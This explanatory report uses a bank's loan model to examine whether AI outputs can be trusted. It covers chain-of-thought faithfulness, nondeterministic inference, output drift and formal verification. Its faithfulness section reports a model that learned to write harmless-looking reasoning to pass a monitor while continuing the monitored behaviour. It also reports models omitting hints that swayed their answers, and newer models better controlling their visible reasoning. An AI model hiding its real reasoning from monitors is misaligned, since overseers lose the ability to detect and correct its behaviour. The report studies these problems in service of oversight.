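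Instructing the model to declare any influence from the applicant's neighbourhood could therefore produce false reports of influence in some of the bank's files and, if Mehta is right about prominence, increase the actual influence in others.

Questioning the model afterwards doesn't help much either. Mehta followed up each answer by asking whether the model had noticed any hints, and in the ordinary condition the model said yes 99.4% of the time. This is too weak to support Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out. The original question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint by processing the text again. The follow-up was also a leading question, and Mehta accepts that models may have said yes because of how it was worded.

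The other obvious remedy is to train models to explain their answers consistently. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues tried this by penalising inconsistent explanations, with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not caused the answer. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for chains of thought that passed a monitor, it learned to write harmless-looking ones and continued the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect. A provider that trains a loan model to give reasons that compliance staff like could unintentionally get a similar result.

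### Ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, since real loan files don't come with the correct decision marked. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for misleading chains of thought on naturally worded questions, without adding hints or editing the responses. Some questions asked for factual comparisons, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. If a model answers yes to both, with a coherent argument each time, at least one of those arguments can't be what determined the model's answer.

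They found such cases to be real but rare, and most chains to be faithful. This result is much more encouraging than those of the hint tests, but the method detects unfaithful chains only through contradictions, so it misses any that are unfaithful without contradicting anything.

In their mathematics problems, a chain also sometimes contained a mistake that the model later corrected without mentioning it. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 when it adds up the perimeter. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. A careful reader can catch this because the steps don't fit together, but can't catch a hidden shortcut like the one in the addition case, because the written steps show no sign of it.

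Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying good ones. For example, if the written reasoning for a loan refusal cites the applicant's neighbourhood, the loan officer has good reason to stop the refusal and investigate. The lack of any such mention is only weak evidence that the neighbourhood didn't affect the decision.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

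Zaman and Srivastava (2026) present the main challenge to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that the test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A short text cannot include everything a model computes in parallel, and an explanation that omits one factor may still be accurate about the others.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models with three to eight billion parameters. The hints were a professor's opinion, a data tag, and black squares beside the suggested option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, when a model switched its answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint. They then ran other tests on these chains.

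One of these replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain must have been contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the failing chains passed this test, and 60% did in the best case. Another test adjusts the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way passed. However, a chain passes if just one step influences the answer, so a pass doesn't show that the other steps did.

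These results conflict less than they seem to, because the same written reasoning can affect the answer and still omit one of its causes. Deleting or unlearning steps tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, while the hint test checks whether it leaves out a cause.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain, using a method called causal mediation analysis. Here is how it would work for the loan, with invented numbers. Take two versions of the file that differ only in the applicant's neighbourhood, and have the model write a page for each. Then mix the files and pages and record the probability of refusal:

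| File | Page | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original neighbourhood | Written for the original | 0.30 |
| New neighbourhood | Written for the original | 0.40 |
| Original neighbourhood | Written for the new one | 0.65 |

Changing the file alone adds 0.10 (the direct effect), and changing the page alone adds 0.35 (the indirect effect). The indirect effect can be this large even if neither page mentions the neighbourhood, because the new page might just put more emphasis on the low savings.

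In the small models, the professor hint had an indirect effect, through the chains, on every question set, although the chains under study did not mention the professor. So these chains helped determine the answers. With the data tag, which gives the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, and the chains looked more like justification after the fact.

### Asking many times

If a chain leaves out a hint only for lack of space, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava test this with a measure they call faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For each question they generate 128 responses and keep the n that switch to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, then

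faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k chains omit the hint. They average the result over the questions. Suppose 20 responses switch and two of them mention the hint. One chain has a 10% chance of mentioning it, five chains have a 45% chance between them, and ten have a 76% chance.

With the professor hint, Google's Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made almost no difference with the tag and the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava also tried two larger models. The score for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, rose with all three hints, though most with the professor. The score for Llama-3.3-70B rose clearly only with the professor.

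They take the rise as a sign that the model was using the hint all along and often left it out of the text. The other possibility is that the model is only occasionally faithful and the measure picks out those occasions. They reply that the curves would then rise in a similar way for every hint. This doesn't settle the question, because the measure goes up with k whenever c is above zero. Under either explanation, the curve will rise for a hint that chains occasionally mention and stay flat for one they almost never mention.

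The measurement also has a weakness. A small language model classified whether each chain mentioned the hint. When checked against human labels, only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine, and it found only 31% of the genuine mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the deletion and unlearning tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

Barez and colleagues respond briefly, accepting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintaining that any notable amount is still dangerous. They also count reasoning as faithful only if it is complete, so the dispute is partly about what "faithful" means.

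Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low hint score does not show that a chain of thought is made up, and researchers should stop reading it that way. The correction matters less to a bank, which has only one page of reasoning on file. If each page had a 13% chance of mentioning the neighbourhood, at least one of 16 pages would mention it about nine times in ten, but the single page the officer signed would still omit it 87% of the time. The omitted factor may be what the applicant or the supervisor needs to know about. In the mediation example, the page did lead to the refusal, but it left out why the model had written it that way.

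Repeated sampling could still be a useful check. If a bank reran a sample of its refusals 16 times each and read the reasoning from every run, it would probably find some influences that the reasoning from a single run had left out. The flat curves for tags and black squares suggest that it would not find all of them.

### Research that relies on the chain

Barez and colleagues examined how often researchers treat the chain of thought as a true account of a model's reasoning. They had GPT-4o sort the 1,000 most recent papers on the subject, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, by how much each depended on the chain being faithful. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the chain were unfaithful. A typical example is a system that diagnoses a model's errors by reading its chain. Another 15.2% showed chains to people as explanations but did not otherwise rely on them.

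The headline figure may well be too high. A human annotator independently classified 100 of the papers and disagreed with GPT-4o's placement of 10 in the dependent group. At that rate, about 100 of the 217 papers would drop out of the group, before adding any that GPT-4o had missed. Most of the disagreements were over papers that used the chain as part of a technical method without claiming that it explained anything.

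The figures for high-stakes fields received extra checks, some of them manual, but they come from few papers. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 depended on the chain, as did 3 of the 13 in law and finance. Some of the medical systems read a scan or a patient's record and write out a diagnosis step by step, which their developers say makes the diagnosis transparent. A hospital that buys such a system should ask whether anyone has tested that claim, for instance by changing a finding in the record and checking whether the written steps account for the new diagnosis.

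### When the model does not need to write

The best reason to trust a chain of thought is that the model could not have reached the answer without it. On a long calculation, a model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later, which makes the text part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this and suggest judging faithfulness task by task. But some models also improve when allowed to produce meaningless extra tokens, such as rows of dots, so the benefit of a long chain can come partly from the additional computation rather than from what the words say.

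Late in 2026, two groups reported that models rely less on written steps than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when instructed to. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

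In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing out a chain of thought. Some design changes also increase this ability. They caution that it is an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models improve.

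A loan application is a fairly easy reasoning problem for a model. The model may need to write down some sums to calculate a 43% debt ratio from the payslips, and an officer can check those sums against the file. But it can probably weigh that ratio against seven months in a job and an employer's letter without writing any steps, and the applicant would most want to rely on the explanation of that weighing. If the bank upgrades to a stronger model, the recommendations may improve while the written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to how the model reached them.

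## Why can the same question get a different answer?

Suppose the bank keeps its current model, and an auditor asks it to rerun the same loan file. The new reasoning may differ from the old, and occasionally the recommendation will too. The bank controls some of the causes, but others arise on the provider's computers, where the bank can't see them.

### Sampling and temperature

Before the software picks a token, it turns the model's scores into probabilities with the formula

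pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens the model knows. Suppose the loan model has just written "Recommendation:" and only three tokens have a serious chance, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "refuse" (score 2) | "approve" (score 1) | "refer" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
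| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. At temperature 1, it would draw "refuse" for the same file about two times in three. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the most probable token, which here is always "refuse".

Computers use a pseudo-random number generator to sample tokens. This is an algorithm whose whole sequence of numbers follows from a starting value called the seed. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, two copies of a model with the same input, settings and seed will choose the same tokens as long as they compute the same probabilities. In practice they often compute slightly different probabilities, which can change the answer even at temperature zero.

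### Rounding

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

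Now suppose the scores for "refuse" and "approve" are both sums of this kind:

| Order of addition | "refuse": 1000, 4, 4 | "approve": 1000, 6, −4 | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1000 | 1010 | approve |
| Last two numbers first | 1010 | 1000 | refuse |
| Exact, without rounding | 1008 | 1002 | refuse |

The file, model and temperature are the same in every row, but the order of addition determines whether the applicant gets the loan.

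Real models have more digits than this, but not many more. They often run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which stores 1.00012 as 1.0, and each result is a sum of many products. The rounding errors rarely matter, because the top token usually has a clear lead, but they do when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of the same question. In one run, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". In the other, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%.

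Once two runs differ in one token, they usually differ in many later ones, because the model generates each token based on those before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, at the same settings. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but in most pairs the second mismatch came almost immediately after the first.

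Longer outputs are therefore more likely to differ between runs. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of changing, about half of all reruns of a 700-token page would differ somewhere, as would practically every rerun of a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured variation in token probabilities instead of in the text. In all four models they tested, the variation was sizeable for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for those close to 0 or 1. Rounding therefore also affects sampling at higher temperatures, and fixing the seed can't fully prevent this. They also suggest that one run may be enough to estimate how easily an answer could change, by checking how many of its tokens had alternatives with similar probabilities.

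A bank with access to the probabilities could use them to send doubtful files to a human underwriter. It would have to check the whole page, because by the time the model reaches its recommendation, the text already written may have made "refuse" almost certain. The near tie may have come much earlier, when the model chose between "however" and "moreover" after describing the employer's letter.

### Other people's requests

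A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors each time, so rounding can make a second run differ from the first only if something changes the order. People often blame the graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models, which do many calculations in parallel and might add up the results in whatever order the calculations finish.

Horace He disputes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. He accepts that the results of some GPU operations depend on which calculation finishes first, but says language models don't normally need those operations to produce text.

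He explains that servers handle requests from many users together, in batches, because this is far more efficient. The software splits each sum in the way that runs fastest for the current batch size, and a different split changes the order of addition. The bank's loan file might share a batch with two other requests at night and 50 at midday. No information passes between the requests, but their number can affect the rounding and therefore the text. A calculation is batch-invariant if each request gets the same result at any batch size.

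Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the team replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 responses were identical.

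That is strong evidence for his explanation, at least on that system. Yuan et al. and Fu et al. still attribute the variation to the order in which parallel calculations run. Their measurements are valid under either explanation, since both teams changed the batch size directly. The distinction matters in practice because a firm can fix a batch effect by changing the software.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the configurations, compared with less than two for the two models that did not write long reasoning. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a larger mathematics test,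 the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Its answers also varied widely in length, with a typical standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens per competition problem.

In these tests, then, the models that wrote the most also varied the most.

### The price of repeatability

Batch-invariant calculations give up some of the shortcuts that make servers fast. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the standard software, and in 42 seconds with the better of its two deterministic versions. The lab had not tried very hard to optimise the deterministic versions.

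Others soon reduced the slowdown. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, added a deterministic mode in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the mode is about 34% slower on average. In LMSYS's tests of an eight-billion-parameter model, running the same prompt 50 times produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode. In deterministic mode, the same input and seed also give the same output every time at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and it did not yet support some of the largest open models.

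A further drawback is that everyone in a batch pays. Gond and colleagues had a server handle 11 requests at once, of which only one needed a repeatable answer. Switching on SGLang's deterministic mode cut the server's total output from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, avoids most of this by checking the text after generating it:

1. The server generates tokens in the usual fast way, in whatever batches suit it.
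2. It then recomputes the recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
3. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, throws away what followed, and carries on from there.

When one request out of 11 had to be repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be repeatable, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens in any test workload. The tests used one small model, so the figures may differ for larger ones. If they are roughly similar, a bank could ask for repeatability on credit decisions and leave its chatbot on the fast setting.

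Greater numerical precision also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, the variation they had measured on the competition problems disappeared, and on the other tests it shrank to a fraction of a percentage point. Storing a model in 32-bit numbers takes twice as much memory as storing it in 16-bit numbers, so they built a version that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

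Thinking Machines Lab notes that deterministic software may give a different result when the GPU or software version changes, although it will then give that result every time. A bank that wants to reproduce a refusal word for word a year later may therefore need the same type of GPU and the same software version as well as the same model.

### Changed and retired models

A bank that rents a model usually can't control any of this. Some providers let customers set a seed but promise little about the results. OpenAI describes the outputs as "mostly deterministic". With each answer, it can return a system fingerprint, a code for the combination of model, infrastructure and settings that produced the answer. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, a changed fingerprint means outputs may differ because the company has changed its systems.

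Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is still not uncommon even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Cohere, another provider, tells customers that a seed will repeat the output in consecutive requests, but that model updates may invalidate the seed. Even these limited tools may be withdrawn. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer reported that the company had deprecated the seed in one of its interfaces and did not offer it in a newer one.

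A provider can also replace the model altogether. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing test questions in the summer of 2026. By the time they ran their final tests, published that November, Google had deprecated the model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left the older model out of their results. A bank that had built a procedure on the older model and reran a file under its name would have got the new model's answer, and might not have noticed.

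Even with a fixed seed and batch-invariant calculation, a bank can't reproduce an answer once the model that produced it is no longer available. The bank can keep a copy of a downloaded open model for as long as it likes, but its access to a rented model depends on how long the provider has agreed to keep that exact version available.

### When the model looks things up

So far the loan file has stayed the same, but it can change in an agent, a system in which a language model uses the result of each action to choose the next. Suppose the bank replaces its single model call with an agent that looks up the applicant's credit record and searches the bank's lending policy and accounts.

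A small difference in wording can now change what the system does. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, an agent writes a database query for records with the status "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on another. If the bank's agent did this while adding up the applicant's debts, it would get a different total on each run, and every later step would use that run's total.

The answer can also change because the agent's inputs change. The applicant's credit record may have gained a new entry overnight, or someone may have revised the lending policy. A database may respond so slowly that the agent continues without it. Setting the temperature to zero prevents none of this. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a rerun on live data is not a repeat of the same experiment. To repeat the experiment, the bank has to save each tool's results and feed them back to the agent.

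The number of steps also matters, because a small rate of variation at each step can make a whole run much less likely to repeat. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and repeats each one identically 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a rerun matches the original at every step is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 100 steps, it falls to about 13%. Real steps are not independent, since one change tends to cause others, so these figures are only an illustration.

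### How often finance outputs change

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) tested five models on three finance tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, turned plain-English questions into database queries, and wrote short client summaries in a fixed format. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The table gives the share of outputs that were identical, character for character.

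| Model | Annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Consistency clearly depended on the type of task. A database query leaves little room for variation because it is short and has few acceptable forms. At a temperature of 0.2, the first four models still produced identical queries every time, while their consistency on the annual reports fell to between 25% and 88%. The order of the retrieved passages also mattered. It had varied in earlier runs, so the test system sorted the passages by fixed rules.

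The evidence doesn't support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusions that larger models vary more and that banks should use models of seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work. Qwen3-235B is almost twice as large as the least consistent model in the table, yet it gave 1,000 identical texts once its calculations were batch-invariant. Small models can also vary, as the eight-billion-parameter model in the SGLang tests did.

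The study is also small. With 16 runs, a result of 12.5% represents two outputs, and the plausible range is 3.5% to 36%. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on database queries at temperature 0.2 than at zero, probably by chance. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores. A bank could still use their method, because it would learn more from running its own files 16 times on its own system than from knowing the model's size.

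### How often decisions change

Comparing answers character by character counts a changed comma as a difference, just as it does a changed decision. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compared only the decisions. They took 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which the judges had split two to one, changed the names, and summarised the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero.

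Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A case counted as unstable even if only one of the 20 answers differed, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, nearly all the answers agreed in many of these cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1, was unstable on 14 of the 50 cases it was tested on.

These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The cases were also unusually hard, since experienced judges had disagreed about them. A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument.

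An applicant near the borderline could be in the same position. In one run, debt payments at 43% of income might outweigh the employer's letter, and in the next the letter might outweigh the debt. Each run could produce a competent page of reasoning, but the loan officer sees only one page and cannot tell that the other was possible. Predicting which files are at risk is also hard, because only 24 of the 500 legal cases were unstable for all three models.

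### Consistently right

Current models are far more accurate, but their scores still drop when they must be right every time. Kelly and colleagues built a test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and arranged them in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times at its provider's default settings.

On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance of getting k answers right out of k. If c of a model's n answers to a question were correct, this is

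C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts combinations. A model that gets five out of six right scores 83% on one try, but only 5/15, or 33%, when four tries must all succeed.

The best five models' scores dropped little when they had to answer the same question correctly on all four tries, staying between 93.8% and 97.5%. When they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in total, their average fell to 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

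These scores measure correctness as well as repeatability. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The scores also understate everyday reliability, because the researchers, while writing the test, kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

The variants are probably the most useful part for a bank. Two applicants with the same finances never submit identical files. One payslip may list the deductions first and another last, and the bank needs the same decision on both. Rerunning one file can't test this. File format also matters, because errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. A bank that gives its model photographs of payslips should test those separately from typed text.

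### Is identical output the right goal?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making models deterministic is usually a mistake. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a system that always returns the same one hides the rest. Rare but dangerous outputs may appear only when testers sample many times, and a model that looks reliable on one wording may fail when someone rephrases the prompt.

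In the loan case, suppose that sampling the model many times on one file would produce 55% refusals and 45% approvals. A deterministic system using the same model might refuse this applicant on every run. An auditor who repeated the test would then see only refusals and might conclude that the case was clear-cut, even though sampling would produce approval almost half the time.

The objection is a good argument against using repeatability as evidence of quality, but a weaker one for letting a bank's decisions vary. A rejected applicant gains nothing if the same system would have approved the loan at another time. The bank can make its decisions on a fixed setting and still sample many times when it tests the model. If it records the seeds and uses software like SGLang's deterministic mode, it can repeat the samples too. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for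 debugging and some audits, and object mainly to making it the default goal.

Stability can mean three things. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that single answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same, so a file that leads to refusal in 55% of runs this month also does so next month. Semantic stability means that the wording may change but the meaning or the outcome does not.

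A lender checking whether it gets the same outcome has to compare the reasons as well as the decision. Suppose the bank reruns its refusal three times. The first rerun refuses for the same reasons in different words. The second refuses but puts the short time in the job ahead of the debts. The third approves. A character-by-character comparison would count all three as failures, as would a draft rule for drug manufacturing that requires identical outputs. The first rerun does the applicant no harm, but the second could change what the bank tells them to fix in the refusal letter. A bank that compared only decisions would miss that change.

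Khatchadourian and Franco suggest requiring several runs to agree before a high-stakes decision goes ahead. This works only if the runs can differ, because 16 reruns on a deterministic system will agree whatever the merits of the case. With sampling on, a split of ten refusals to six approvals would be a good reason to give the file to a human underwriter. A unanimous result would show only that the model strongly favours one answer.

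## Can an answer be checked without following the reasoning?

Agreement between runs can't show that a refusal is right, so the bank needs another check. A few kinds of answer are easy to check without knowing how the model reached them. If a model gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, even if the model guessed.

A bank can check whether an AI's loan decision is correct. It can also check whether each written step follows from the applicant's file and the earlier steps, or whether the model named in the contract produced the text. An answer that passes one of these checks can still fail another. For example, the right model may have run, and every written step may follow, even though the refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

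### Proofs a computer can check

Formal proof is the strictest way to check steps. In a language such as Lean, someone writes a statement precisely enough for a computer to process, then a proof in which every step applies one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks these rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

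Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof, and the model can try again. People still have to trust the checker, but it is a small amount of code.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and experts took months to verify it. Claude's Lean version has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than anyone will read. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and Claude agents wrote everything else in 11 days. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so a reader needs to understand only that one line and the definitions behind it to know what the proof establishes.

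When an answer has no formal proof, people have to find its mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) from the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, which a human referee with hundreds of papers to read might easily miss.

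### What the proof covers

A checked proof establishes only its own statement. In pure mathematics that statement is often short and familiar, but with software someone has to decide which property to prove, and the proof's usefulness depends on that choice.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests cover only the inputs tried, while each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes.

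EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that apply to 239 entry points, not to everything in the libraries. The proofs assume a modelled computer that has a fixed amount of memory and runs one thread at a time. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmer wrote into the code), but a program without any of these faults could still return a wrong answer.

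The statement can also be wrong without anyone noticing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post from a company that sells verification, gives an example from Cornish and colleagues. A model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. In its translation, the model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

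A formal description may also fail to match the program it is supposed to describe. When researchers asked Claude for a description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the one in the original research paper on the algorithm. This passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus report that, across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the real code.

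A high verification rate can mislead. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier team's method of writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of short programming tasks. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement, and 94.7% had no formal requirement on their output.

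The 1.9% looks worse than it is. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier team's prompt did not ask for such requirements, and that a program can state a meaningful requirement without referring to a separate definition. But most people who read "99.1% verified" would assume that the programs did what their users wanted.

Even a properly linked requirement may be too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the formal requirement is only that the output be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would therefore pass. Their own system ties every proof to a requirement, yet 11.5% of its verified programs in one test set and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests.

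A sensible precaution is to prevent the model from changing the statement it has to prove. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) describes storing theorem statements in a separate folder and using other tools to confirm that the finished proofs match them. People then have much less to read, though they still have to read it carefully.

The bank could use a proof for part of the loan decision. If its policy forbids lending when debt payments exceed 40% of income, a programmer could prove that the approval software never breaks this rule. The proof would not show that 40% is a sensible limit or that the 43% in this applicant's file is correct. Nobody can prove from payslips and a letter that a person will fail to repay.

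### No failures in 300 cases

When the bank has no proof, it can count the model's mistakes. Suppose it wants to know how often the model misreads the income on a payslip, which a clerk can check by eye. It tests 300 representative files and finds no mistakes.

The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 1% and 300 cases. So a model that misread more than 1% of payslips would have had less than about a 5% chance of passing the test. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

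The rule of three is a general shortcut that puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n cases without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Showing that errors are rare takes a lot of testing. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. If an expert took 20 minutes to establish the right answer for each case, that would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's work. Any failure weakens the result. With one mistake in 300 cases, the bank could show only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

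The error rate in a small group could also be much higher than the overall limit. If only 15 of the 300 applicants were self-employed, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 18% for them. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the model because it passed this test. If a provider tried 20 versions that each misread 1% of payslips, there would be a 63% chance that at least one made no mistakes in 300 cases, assuming the versions' errors were independent.

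The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose the model misreads 0.2% of typed payslips and 4% of photographed ones, and the bank then launches a phone app:

| | Typed | Photographed | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the test | 95% | 5% | 0.39% |
| After the app launches | 50% | 50% | 2.1% |

The same model now makes more than five times as many mistakes. The original test was sound. The error rate really was below 1% at the time, and a model with an error rate of 0.39% has about a 31% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. A recession could similarly make a model's predictions of repayment less accurate. If the provider updates the model, the bank strictly has to start counting again.

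### Checking one page against the file

Testing gives the bank an error rate, but the applicant wants to know about one decision. The loan officer can check parts of the model's page directly. Suppose it lists debt payments of $1,720 a month and income of $4,000. The officer confirms the 43% with a calculator, then looks at the payslip and finds that $4,000 is take-home pay. The bank's policy uses income before tax, which is $5,000, so the correct ratio is 34.4%. Recomputing the ratio would not have caught this error because the arithmetic was right.

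Citations need a similar two-part check. The officer has to confirm that the cited document exists and then that it supports the sentence citing it. This check can still miss omissions. The page might correctly cite the employer's letter for the seven months in the job but leave out the nine years at a sister company, which the letter mentions two lines further down.

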